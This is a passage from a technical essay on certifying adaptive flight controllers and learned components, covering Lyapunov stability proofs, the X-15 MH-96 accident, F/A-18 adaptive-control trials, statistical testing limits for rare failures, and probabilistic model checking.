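Faster adaptation tightens the error bound but reduces the delay margin. Nguyen described the same reduction at high adaptation rates, and Jacklin noted that high rates often cause rapid oscillation, especially when the sensor signals are noisy. In this example, faster adaptation raises the frequency of small swings from about one every seven seconds at γ = 1 to more than one a second at γ = 100, but does not make them die out sooner.

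The same formulas can also be used to design the controller. If the delay margin must be at least 0.1 seconds, γ can be no more than about 9, and the guaranteed upper limit on the error is then 0.67 degrees per second. If a customer wanted a guarantee of 0.3, the designers would know before anyone wrote the code that they needed a different design.

### What a Lyapunov proof leaves open

Jacklin objected mainly that Lyapunov proofs guarantee eventual stability but not how fast the controller learns. A controller that learns too slowly may be useless for its task. Suppose the pilot gives no command and the aircraft sits at *x* = 0 with *k* = 0. The product *ex* is zero, so the controller learns nothing. The proof still holds because *V* is not rising, but the aircraft remains unstable.

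If γ = 1 and a gust sets the nose pitching at 0.1 degrees per second, *k* takes about 3.0 seconds to reach 1, the value at which the motion stops growing. After a gust a hundred times weaker, *k* takes about 7.6 seconds because the controller has a smaller error to adapt to. The error peaks at about 1 degree per second in both cases, half the guaranteed ceiling. The error bound is therefore sound, though cautious, but the time has no upper bound because *k* would take even longer to reach 1 after a still weaker gust.

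A controller that keeps learning after it has settled starts to fit its settings to sensor noise. One remedy is persistent excitation, adding small deliberate control movements so that the controller always has something to learn from, but this makes flight less steady. Another is to switch off learning when the error is small. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, suggested using either or both.

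Noise does this in the pitch controller. When the pilot commands nothing and the model is at rest, the update rule reduces to γ times the square of the measured pitch rate, which is never negative, so noise can only raise *k*. If *k* drifted from 2 to 10, the delay margin would fall from 0.60 seconds to 0.15, even with learning switched off. Nguyen described this general problem as parameter drift, in which the disturbance and the control action both stay within limits while the learned parameter grows without limit. Designers can cap the parameter, but the aircraft then follows commands less closely.

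The proof also covers only the equations the engineers wrote down. The pitch controller's equations contain no delay, so *V*′ = −*e*² still holds at γ = 100, even though a real aircraft with a delay of 0.02 seconds would be unstable. Leaving out structural flexing or limits on actuator speed causes the same problem. Barrier certificates, which prove that a system never enters an unsafe region, also depend on the model.

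In the worked example, the error can stay bounded even after damage changes the aircraft's equations. If *a* jumps from 1 to 3 after the controller has settled, the ideal gain becomes 4. The controller's gain is again 2 too low, so *V* restarts at 2/γ and the same error ceiling applies. If the gain were fixed at 2, the aircraft would diverge. Jacklin concluded that nothing could be said about stability if damage altered the aircraft's dynamics from those in the proof, which is too harsh for this example. But the ceiling depends on the size of the jump, which the engineers must assume in advance, and a second jump before the controller had recovered from the first could double the ceiling.

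Lyapunov's method is also limited as a source of performance criteria because it can establish that a system is stable but, as Nguyen pointed out, not how close it is to instability. Some of its predictions are too conservative for practical use. Jacklin added that most engineers find these proofs hard to follow, and a certification official may give little credit to an argument that only specialists understand.

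### Distance to the nearest failure

Another approach is to measure how much the aircraft itself would have to change before the controller failed. Suppose the elevator's effectiveness is *b*, normally 1, so that *x*′ = *ax* + *bu*. With a fixed gain of 2, the aircraft is stable as long as *a* is less than 2*b*. If only one of them changed, *a* could double or *b* could halve before stability was lost. But if *a* rises while *b* falls, a change of one third in each is enough, so engineers who tested one property at a time would overestimate the margin.

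Jacklin described several NASA attempts to find such combinations for adaptive controllers. One method divides the possible values into an admissible domain and a failure domain, then enlarges a region around the expected values, keeping its proportions, until it touches the failure domain. Enlarging a square around *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 this way gives the answer of one third. Real aircraft have too many properties for anyone to map the boundary by hand, so NASA's Langley Research Center developed RASCLE, a program meant to find unstable regions in as few simulation runs as possible by searching in whichever direction stability falls fastest.

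For an adaptive controller, the list of properties has to include the learned gain, the delay and the sensor noise. If it covered only *a* and *b*, the ideal version of the pitch controller would seem able to handle almost anything, since it can recover from any fixed value of *a* and any positive value of *b*. The result also depends on how the properties are scaled, so someone has to decide whether a 10% error in the aircraft's weight counts the same as a 10% loss of elevator. Engineers can instead weight each combination by its probability, but Jacklin warned that safe flight requires stability in rare corner cases too.

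### The X-15 and a gain at the edge of stability

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three built had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers that aircraft's 65 flights, which reached as high as 354,200 feet. The air at that height is so thin that the control surfaces have almost no effect, and they become effective again quickly on the way down, so the controller had to adapt to large changes in how the aircraft responded.

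Like the pitch controller above, the MH-96 compared the aircraft's rotation with a reference model, but it set its gain differently. It raised the gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then tried to keep the oscillation below a preset size. It was designed to work with almost no gain margin, and its stability depended on measuring that oscillation correctly.

Much of the MH-96's record is good. During re-entry it damped out swings earlier than the fixed-gain system on the other two X-15s, and NASA considered it superior for flights outside the atmosphere. On a simulator it gave acceptable handling even when engineers altered the aircraft's stability so much that nobody could fly it unaided. In denser air, pilots rated the two systems about equally. The MH-96 was designed to hold the damping ratio at 0.5, where a higher ratio means that swings die away more quickly.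 The fixed-gain system let the ratio vary above 0.3, and pilots could not feel the difference.

Pilots normally sense a loss of airspeed through the stick, but the uniform response that the MH-96's designers wanted removed that cue. When pilots levelled out before landing, they had to push the stick forward abruptly when they would usually have been pulling back. Some began trimming the nose down beforehand to make the stick feel more normal.

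The gain often drifted from its critical value, usually without consequence, but on two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. NASA traced these incidents to large, slow signals that saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation the controller was designed to detect. Detecting no oscillation, the controller raised the gain past the stable limit. The surfaces then moved back and forth at their maximum rate, and the oscillation sustained itself. Because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, saturation in pitch left no control movement available for roll.

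On 15 November 1967 an X-15 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) called it the only flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* places the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound.

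Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstructed the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, a motor in a wingtip experiment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights and then the loss of his pitch and roll dampers, but ground controllers kept telling him that the flight looked good. He was probably also misreading an instrument that had two display modes. The aircraft drifted sideways and entered a spin. After about half a minute it came out into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a violent oscillation, driving the control surfaces to their limits at 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

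Barshi and colleagues concluded that the arcing triggered the accident and that the loads from the oscillation destroyed the aircraft. The flight would very probably have been recoverable if ground control had abandoned the mission when the malfunctions appeared, and the oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control. The caption to Edwards Air Force Base's archive photograph *X-15 in flight* cites a NASA report for a shorter explanation, that a stable but non-robust adaptive controller caused the crash. This describes the last half-minute well enough but leaves out the chain of failures that put the aircraft into the dive.

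In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the 1967 X-15 crash by cutting the effectiveness of the right tail surface by 80%. Under their model of the MH-96, the aircraft drifted about 15° off heading and later went into a spinning dive, much as in 1967. When they replaced the MH-96 with a controller based on a Lyapunov proof, the simulated aircraft recovered and completed the manoeuvre. The new controller took account of the limits on surface movement and adapted only to the part of the error that those limits did not cause.

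The result supports designing for saturation from the start. One simulated failure can't establish Dydek and colleagues' much broader claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. They simulated a permanent loss of control on one side, whereas the real disturbance was intermittent and electrical. They also replaced the pilot, who was working from misleading instruments, with a simple feedback loop.

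### What pilots noticed on the F/A-18

NASA tested adaptive controllers again in about 2010 and 2011, using a modified F/A-18 fighter. In *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues compared three adaptive designs that added corrections to the same non-adaptive baseline. The simplest in effect learned one parameter for pitch and one for roll. The intermediate design had extra terms to restrain its learning, and the most complex also learned to cancel outside disturbances. All the tests took place near 240 knots and 25,000 feet. Software simulated damage by removing 80% of the aircraft's pitch damping or 117% of its roll damping, which was enough to make a rolling motion accelerate on its own. Pilots then tracked another aircraft and scored the handling on the Cooper–Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10.

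One test checked whether adaptive controllers would make a healthy aircraft handle worse. The only pilot who flew all four controllers in that condition found the two simpler adaptive designs satisfactory, but gave the most complex one a 5 for manoeuvring onto the target, even though his tracking error with it was only slightly worse than with the baseline. The recordings showed that one of its learned parameters was oscillating, which kept changing how the aircraft responded to the stick.

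The error criterion had the same weakness in the simulated loss of pitch damping. The intermediate design brought this pilot's tracking error back to about the level of a healthy aircraft, yet he rated it 5, compared with 2 for the healthy aircraft under the baseline controller. Hanson and colleagues concluded that tracking error alone was not enough to judge an adaptive controller.

The worst episode came with the loss of roll damping. The other aircraft's wingtip vortex pushed steadily on the F/A-18, and the intermediate design adapted to the resulting error as if the aircraft's own dynamics had changed. Its learned parameter had been cancelling the failure, but it moved to zero, which brought the failure back, and then to an equal and opposite value, which doubled it. The pilot and the controller were soon amplifying each other's corrections in a severe oscillation. This case fits Nguyen's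 warning that incorrect learning is worse than none. The pilot repeated the task, and the published score and tracking error come from the second attempt, so they leave out the design's worst behaviour.

Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues tested two other failures in a companion set of flights, reported in *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*. In the first, moving the stick sideways also pitched the nose. Under the most complex design, three pilots gave the same scores for precise tracking as they had given the healthy aircraft. In the second, half of the horizontal tail was stuck. The adaptive designs greatly reduced the roll error, but the two pilots' scores showed no clear trend. Schaefer and colleagues estimated an overall improvement of roughly 50%, based on average pilot scores.

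That percentage is only a rough guide, because only two or three pilots flew each failure, all in a single flight condition. The flights provide stronger evidence about the criteria. In several cases the tracking error improved but the pilots' handling scores did not, or the reverse. A certification test for a piloted aircraft would therefore need a handling criterion alongside the five in the table, and would have to include the aggressive flying and steady disturbances that triggered the problems.

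NASA's Space Launch System rocket has an adaptive controller that borrows concepts from the X-15, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. NASA tested a prototype of the rocket's autopilot software on the same F/A-18, using a real vibration of the airframe that engineers could safely destabilise. One aim was to show that the controller could regain stability when the control system and the structure began to excite each other. The equations in an ordinary Lyapunov proof do not cover this problem.

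### Fast learning with a filter

L1 adaptive control is meant to avoid the conflict between error and delay margin. The controller estimates the mismatch between aircraft and model very quickly, but passes its correction through a filter that removes rapid changes before they reach the elevator. Its developers say this separates estimation from control and guarantees robustness even with fast adaptation.

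The pitch example shows why this can work. Suppose the filter passes changes slower than about 5 radians per second. As the estimation becomes faster and faster, the controller approaches

*u* = *r* − 5*x* + 5∫(*r* − *x*)d*t*

The delay margin of this loop is about 0.24 seconds. As γ rises, the margin approaches a fixed value set by the filter, whereas in the earlier design it shrank towards zero.

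Engineers have tested the L1 adaptive controller on a small unmanned aircraft. They added dynamics that were missing from the controller's design model, following a benchmark from the early 1980s that had exposed the limitations of adaptive controllers of that time. The L1 controller remained stable and predictable. According to an Edwards Air Force Base photograph caption from about 2016, the US Air Force Test Pilot School had recently validated an adaptive controller much more robust than the X-15's. A University of Illinois team had built it to adapt to any fly-by-wire aircraft. The caption gives neither the method nor any measured margin, so it is weak evidence for a particular criterion.

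Some control theorists object that L1 control is hardly adaptive because its gains are fixed, as the equation above shows. In the limit of very fast estimation, the example becomes an ordinary proportional-integral controller, which responds to the present pitch rate and the accumulated error and has been standard in industry for generations. The developers argue that older adaptive designs were too ambitious because they tried to cancel the whole mismatch, including changes too fast for any actuator. L1 control aims only for the response that the filter makes achievable.

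If the critics are right that the controller behaves almost like a fixed linear one, engineers can again calculate approximate gain and phase margins, at least while the surfaces stay within their limits. But the developers would then have to show what the fast estimation adds. If a conventional controller with the same fixed gains met the same limits after the same damage, it would be easier to certify.

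## How much testing does a statistical criterion need?

A controller may recover from damage within ten seconds on one run and fail to on the next, because gusts, sensor noise and random choices differ between runs. One pass therefore proves little, and the criterion has to change from "passes the test" to "fails with probability at most *p*, at confidence *c*".

Suppose *p* is 1%. A system that fails 1% of the time passes *n* independent runs with probability 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 299 runs. A worse system is even less likely to pass them all. A tester who sees 299 runs without a failure can therefore claim a failure probability of at most 1% at 95% confidence. For confidence *c*, the number of failure-free runs required is *n* = ln(1 − *c*)/ln(1 − *p*), rounded up, which is roughly 3/*p* at 95% confidence. If the test plan allows one failure, it requires 473 runs, and if it allows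 two, it requires 628.

The 95% means that a system that missed the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It is not the probability that the system meets the limit. The test can also reject good systems. A system that fails only once in 1,000 runs, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs, and so of failing the test.

The runs must also be independent draws from the conditions the system will meet in service. Replaying one recorded gust 299 times through a deterministic controller counts as a single run.

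### One failure in a billion hours

Failure rates per hour work the same way. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*), which falls to 5% when *t* is about 3/λ. For the FAA's four ceilings, this gives:

| Ceiling per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time with one unit | Time with 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (minor) | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
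| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 60,000 hours in its lifetime, would log only 2% of the hours in the last row, so even a record with no failures would not be enough.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined several possible ways around this problem. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter per hour than the FAA's ceiling. They calculated that a tester would wait about 10¹⁰ hours on average to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but they thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

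One possible shortcut is to fit a model to a program's early improvement as engineers remove bugs, then try to predict when it will be reliable enough. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one, removing six bugs lowered the failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. The fitted trend reached the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. (The match with the table is a coincidence.) For the other five programs, finding the last bug needed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

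Testing faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs slowly. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can check an input in a tenth of a second, 16 months of testing would be enough. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs per second, so testing it at that rate would be no faster than real time.

Redundancy could make failures much rarer if separately written versions of a program fail independently, but independence is as hard to demonstrate as the reliability itself. Suppose three teams each write a version and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in 10¹² executions. To see why independence is hard to demonstrate, suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together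 about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a tester could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. With no useful initial belief, an observer who sees *t*₀ hours without failure should estimate the chance of surviving another *t* hours as *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is therefore only one half, and an even chance of surviving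 a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing. If the target is an even chance of surviving a million hours and only a thousand hours of testing are possible, the observer must have given the system nearly that chance before testing began.

Littlewood and Strigini then asked where such a strong belief could come from. One possible source is a good development method. But if a method has produced ten systems and all ten met the target, an observer with no prior knowledge should give the next system an 11/12 (92%) chance of meeting it, which is weak support for a claim about one failure in a billion hours. Mathematical proof is another possible source, but proofs can contain errors and, like the Lyapunov proof for the pitch controller, cover only a description of the system. Combining a good process with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood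 and Strigini did not expect a dramatic improvement.

A system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ could exist, but nobody could establish that rate by running it. Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options: relax the requirement to a rate that testers can measure, or give up measuring. The FAA effectively takes the second by using development assurance for software. Other industries have the same difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding grade of software, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

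### Miles instead of hours

Cars are an easier case because the benchmark, human driving, is less demanding. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used the US figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same formula as for the 299 runs, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. At that speed, the human rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, roughly 270 times the maximum rate allowed for a single catastrophic failure in an airliner.

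The 275 million miles is a minimum, since it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars did have fatal crashes but were 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating this at 95% confidence. That would take the same fleet about 500 years. Testing against more common events takes far less driving. Showing that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, and showing the same for reported crashes would take 1.6 million miles without a crash.

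With 10,000 cars, the 275 million miles would take only about 46 days. But the developer would have to put 10,000 unproven cars on the road before having the evidence that they were safe enough to be there. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that accurate measurement might not be possible until a great many such cars were in use.

### Starting from prior evidence

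An assessor usually has some evidence about a system before testing it. A driverless car, for example, may have a simple, well-verified backup that can bring it to a safe stop, which justifies some confidence before the first road test. Ordinary Bayesian methods can use this evidence, but they require a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify a particular prior, and when failures are rare, the result depends heavily on which one they choose.

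Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the part of the prior that the assessor can defend, and assumes the worst about the rest. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver, with a death rate of at most ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. The assessor wants to show that the car is no worse than a human, with a rate of at most *p* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at ε and the other 10% just above *p*, where an unsafe car would be hardest to detect.

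The odds that the car is safe therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. After *n* miles without a death, the odds grow by a factor of about e^((*p* − ε)*n*). They need to grow by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, the odds begin at 1 to 9 and the car needs 476 million miles. This prior can never support a claim stricter than ε, however far the car drives without a death.

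The saving is real, but it depends on the assessor's 90% prior confidence, and it does not make testing practical for aviation. If an assessor is 90% confident that a flight control function fails at most once in 10¹¹ hours, the same formula still requires about 750 million failure-free hours to establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence. A million hours of testing would improve the odds by a tenth of one per cent, so the assessor would have to be almost 95% confident before testing began. The formula gives Littlewood and Strigini's objection a better mathematical basis.

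Failures add many miles to the testing this method requires. Zhao and colleagues considered a fleet with 43 fatal crashes whose developer wants to claim a rate 20% below that of human drivers. The standard calculation requires about 5 billion miles, and the conservative one 79 billion. Updates can also eliminate the benefit. Once version A has driven its 69 million miles, version B needs no further testing if the assessor is certain that B is no less safe. B needs another 19 million miles if the assessor is 99% sure, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% sure. The last figure is more than A needed because the assessor had a strong belief about A's safety but for B has only the comparison with A.

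All these figures assume that the failure rate is constant and that each mile is independent of the others. Recent work has tested how much the results depend on such assumptions. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derived a general worst-case formula for the chance that software will handle its next *m* tasks correctly, given its record so far. They stressed that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim and a particular model of failure. The worst case for "the failure rate is below *p*" differs from the worst case for "the next thousand tasks will succeed", so an assessor who substitutes one for the other may be too optimistic.

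Independence between test runs also matters a great deal. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which a failure can change the chance that the next run fails. According to Salako and Muhammad, work with this model showed that even small departures from independence can significantly change the result.

The amount of testing needed also depends on how much detail the failure records contain. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but many logs record only that it failed. This makes no difference as long as there are no failures. But suppose the monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct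 decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who ignores the type of failure would require about 10¹⁰ more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence. One who takes the type into account would require about 10¹³, because in the worst case a good monitor almost never makes that mistake. If the assessor can't rule out that good monitors never make it at all, no number of further correct decisions is enough. In this example, ignoring the type of failure understates the testing needed by a factor of a thousand or more, even though that analysis also assumes the worst prior.

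The same paper examined an assessor who doubts that successive decisions are independent. This assessor's worst-case confidence rises and then falls towards zero as the clean record grows. A very long run of successes could mean that the monitor is reliable, or that the car has stayed in easy conditions.

### Making failures common in simulation

If failures are too rare to observe, engineers can use importance sampling, which means making failures common in a simulator and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose an automatic landing system fails in one approach in a million, always in strong gusts. By another of Kalra and Paddock's formulas, estimating that probability to within 20% takes about 96 failures, and therefore about 96 million ordinary simulated approaches. If the engineers simulate strong gusts so often that one approach in 100 fails, 9,600 approaches will produce about 96 failures.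 Each then counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, because the simulation made it 10,000 times more likely than in reality.

In general, each failure gets the weight *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), where *P* is the real probability of the conditions *x* and *Q* is the probability used in the simulation. The estimate is right on average if *P* is right, the simulator is realistic, and *Q* gives every kind of failure some chance to appear. The requirement that *P* be right is demanding, because if the strong gusts are ten times as common as the weather model assumes, the true failure probability is ten times the estimate, and extra runs will not reveal the error. Salako and Muhammad list importance sampling among the methods that typically need either a validated simulation model or other detailed inputs, such as a full prior.

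The gain is also smaller in practice than in this simplified example, because engineers do not know beforehand which conditions cause failures. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) estimated crash probabilities for a complete driving system in simulated motorway traffic, using an adaptive form of importance sampling that learns which conditions to sample as it runs. This method was two to 20 times faster than ordinary random sampling.

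Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure, instead of estimating a probability. A learning algorithm runs the search by controlling the random events in a simulator, such as gusts, sensor errors and the movements of other aircraft. The simulator must allow this control, but the method needs no access to the internal state of the system under test. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) applied it to a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. It was better than random search at finding near mid-air collisions, and those it found were more probable.

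That makes it useful to designers, who can fix what it finds. It is much weaker evidence for certification, because a search that finds nothing may have missed the cases that fail. Unlike the 299 runs, it gives a tester no way to calculate how much confidence a result with no failures justifies.

### Using the worst result as the limit

The methods so far require a pass limit before testing starts. Scenario theory, which comes from control engineering, instead derives the limit from the test results. In its simplest form, the tester runs *N* random tests, records a measure such as settling time, and takes the worst value as the bound. If the system exceeds a certain settling time in exactly 1% of runs, the worst of *N* results falls below that time only if all *N* do. The probability of this is 0.99ᴺ, which is just under 5% for 299 runs. So if the slowest of 299 simulated recoveries took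 4.2 seconds, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of future recoveries will take longer.

The arithmetic is the same as before, but the result is more informative for a controller that adapts, because it gives a performance figure that designers can compare between versions. It also requires no assumption about how settling times are distributed. Mandrioli and Maggio (2021), in *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics*, applied the method to a remote health-care service, a video encoder and a traffic-routing system. They found that scenario theory gave better guarantees, with higher confidence, than Monte Carlo estimation or extreme value theory, which uses the largest observed values to model rarer ones.

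Testers still have to decide what to vary. Mandrioli and Maggio advised randomising every influence on performance that is unknown during development, including whatever the system is supposed to adapt to. Varying things that will be fixed in service makes the bound needlessly cautious, while fixing something that will vary means the bound does not apply in service. For the pitch controller, the learned gain at the start of each run is one of the things to vary, since a bound obtained with every run starting at 2.0 would not cover an aircraft whose gain had drifted to 2.6.

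A more serious gap for safety is that the bound doesn't cover the remaining 1% of runs, in which the controller might take 4.3 seconds to recover or never recover. Reducing that share to one in a billion would take 3 billion test runs.

### Bounds for a learned component

A frozen network always responds the same way to a given image, so the uncertainty is about which images it will receive. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new image wrong, and its measured error is the share it got wrong in a test. A generalisation bound limits how far the true error can exceed the measured error. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has made such bounds an objective for learned components.

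If the network is fixed and the *n* test images are fresh, independent draws from the conditions of use, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(1/δ)/2*n*)

For an allowance of 1% at 95% confidence, *n* must be about 15,000. If the runway network puts the aircraft more than a metre from its true position on 2% of those images, we can be 95% confident that its true error is at most 3%. The formula does not depend on the number of weights or on how the developers trained them, so it works even for a network that nobody can interpret. But halving the allowance takes four times as many images, so 0.5% needs 60,000 and 0.1% needs 1.5 million.

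The 299 runs were enough for a limit of 1% only because none of them failed. Hoeffding's inequality requires more runs because it holds for any measured error, including values near 50%, where chance affects the count most.

An error bound per image is also not enough to support a safety claim per hour. At ten images a second, an error rate of 3% means a wrong position about every three seconds. The rest of the system has to catch these errors, for example by comparing successive images with each other and with the aircraft's motion. Whether it can catch them depends on how they cluster, which the bound does not cover.

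Developers would like to use the training images as well, since they usually have many more of them. The formula does not apply to those images, because training selected the weights to fit them. A bound from training data has to hold for every network that training might have produced. If there are *M* of these, ln(1/δ) in the formula becomes ln(*M*/δ). If each of the runway network's 500,000 weights occupies 32 bits, *M* is 2 to the power of 16 million, and with 15,000 training images the allowance is 19, or 1,900%. The bound is correct but useless, because no error can exceed 100%. Reducing the allowance to 1% would take about 55 billion images.

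More refined bounds take into account that training constrains many of the weights only loosely. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained such a bound of about 16% on the error of a network of similar size that classified handwritten digits. The network's measured error on fresh images was about 3%. Earlier bounds for such networks had mostly exceeded 100%, so this was an achievement, but a developer who can collect fresh test images will get a much tighter bound from them.

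### What breaks the guarantee

The easiest mistake to make is treating dependent samples as independent. A developer might obtain 15,000 runway images by filming ten landings, with 1,500 frames from each. Frames from one landing share the same light, weather and runway. In the extreme case, the network gets all the frames of a landing right or all of them wrong, so the test contains only ten independent cases and the allowance is 39% instead of 1%. Counting landings instead of frames corrects the mistake but makes the test far more expensive.

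Changed conditions have a similar effect. Suppose the network errs on 1% of dry runways and 20% of wet ones, and 5% of the test images show wet runways. Its overall error is just under 2%. At an airport where the runway is wet 40% of the time, the error would be 8.6%, even though the network had not changed and the original test was sound. A statistical criterion therefore has to come with an operational design domain (the conditions under which the component is meant to work) and an estimate of how common each condition is. A list of permitted conditions alone would not have revealed this problem, since the test images and the airport both include wet and dry runways.

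Reusing a test set is harder to detect because each test looks valid on its own. If developers prepare 100 versions of a network, try them all on the same 15,000 images and keep the best, the correct allowance is 1.6%, from the same formula with *M* = 100, which is still tolerable. But if they look at each score before deciding what to change next, the test images in effect become training data for later versions, and the correction for 100 versions fixed beforehand no longer applies. It is safer to keep a final test set that the developers never see and to use it once.

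Repeated attempts weaken the 299-run test in the same way. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing all 299 runs without a failure. If its developer may start again after every unsuccessful attempt, the system has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

Fixing the fault after each failure changes the system, but a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make the system. They thought the only way to gain confidence in a repair was to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure resulting from it. A component that goes on learning in service has the same problem, because any change to its settings could introduce a fault and nobody repeats the test after each change.

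## What can be proved about such a system before it operates?

Formal methods are techniques for proving that a system has certain properties, usually by computer. A proof can cover every case in a mathematical description of the system, while a test covers only the cases that were run. This makes proof attractive when the alternative is to test for 3 billion hours of flight without a failure. Formal methods can handle systems whose responses vary, but engineers first have to separate the variation with known probabilities from the rest.

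### Known chances and open choices

In formal methods, "non-determinism" has a narrower meaning than in the rest of this field. If a planner draws random numbers and its designers know the odds, its behaviour is probabilistic. A model is non-deterministic only where it includes a choice with no assigned probabilities, such as which way another pilot will turn. A proof can average over the outcomes of a probabilistic step, but it has to hold for every possible non-deterministic choice.

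A Markov decision process combines non-deterministic choice with probability. In each state, as *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes it, the system first selects one of several actions non-deterministically. It then moves to the next state at random, according to the probabilities attached to that action, and repeats the process. A criterion for such a model can be "the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most *p*". A probabilistic model checker, which is a program, calculates the highest probability that any series of choices could produce and compares it with *p*.

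Suppose an unmanned aircraft meets three other aircraft during a flight. Each encounter is either easy, with a failure probability of 0.001, or hard, with a failure probability of 0.01. The model checker works backwards from the last encounter. Before the third encounter, the worst-case failure probability is 0.01. Before the second, the aircraft may fail in that encounter or survive it and fail in the third, which gives 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199. Before the first, the same calculation gives 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0199 ≈ 0.0297, which exceeds the limit of 0.01 for the whole flight. With 100 encounters, this method would need 100 steps, whereas checking every sequence of easy and hard encounters would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰ sequences.

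If the engineers know that 10% of encounters are hard, independently of each other, the average failure probability per encounter is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0019. Over three encounters this comes to about 0.0057. Whether the aircraft meets the limit therefore depends on what the engineers may assume about its surroundings:

| Assumption | Failure probability per flight | Limit of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
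| Every encounter is easy | 0.0030 | Met |
| 10% are hard, independently | 0.0057 | Met |
| Between 5% and 20% are hard, independently | at most 0.0084 | Met |
| Any encounter may be hard | at most 0.0297 | Missed |

The third row uses an interval model, in which engineers give a range for each uncertain probability instead of a single figure. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to analyse such models with an existing tool. Here, the aircraft meets the limit as long as no more than about 26% of encounters are hard. A regulator could ask the developer to show with traffic data that the share is no higher than this.

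The failure probability on some flights can also be much higher than the average. If the hard encounters cluster so that one flight in ten has three of them and the rest have none, the average failure probability is still about 0.0057, but on the flights with three hard encounters it is 0.0297.

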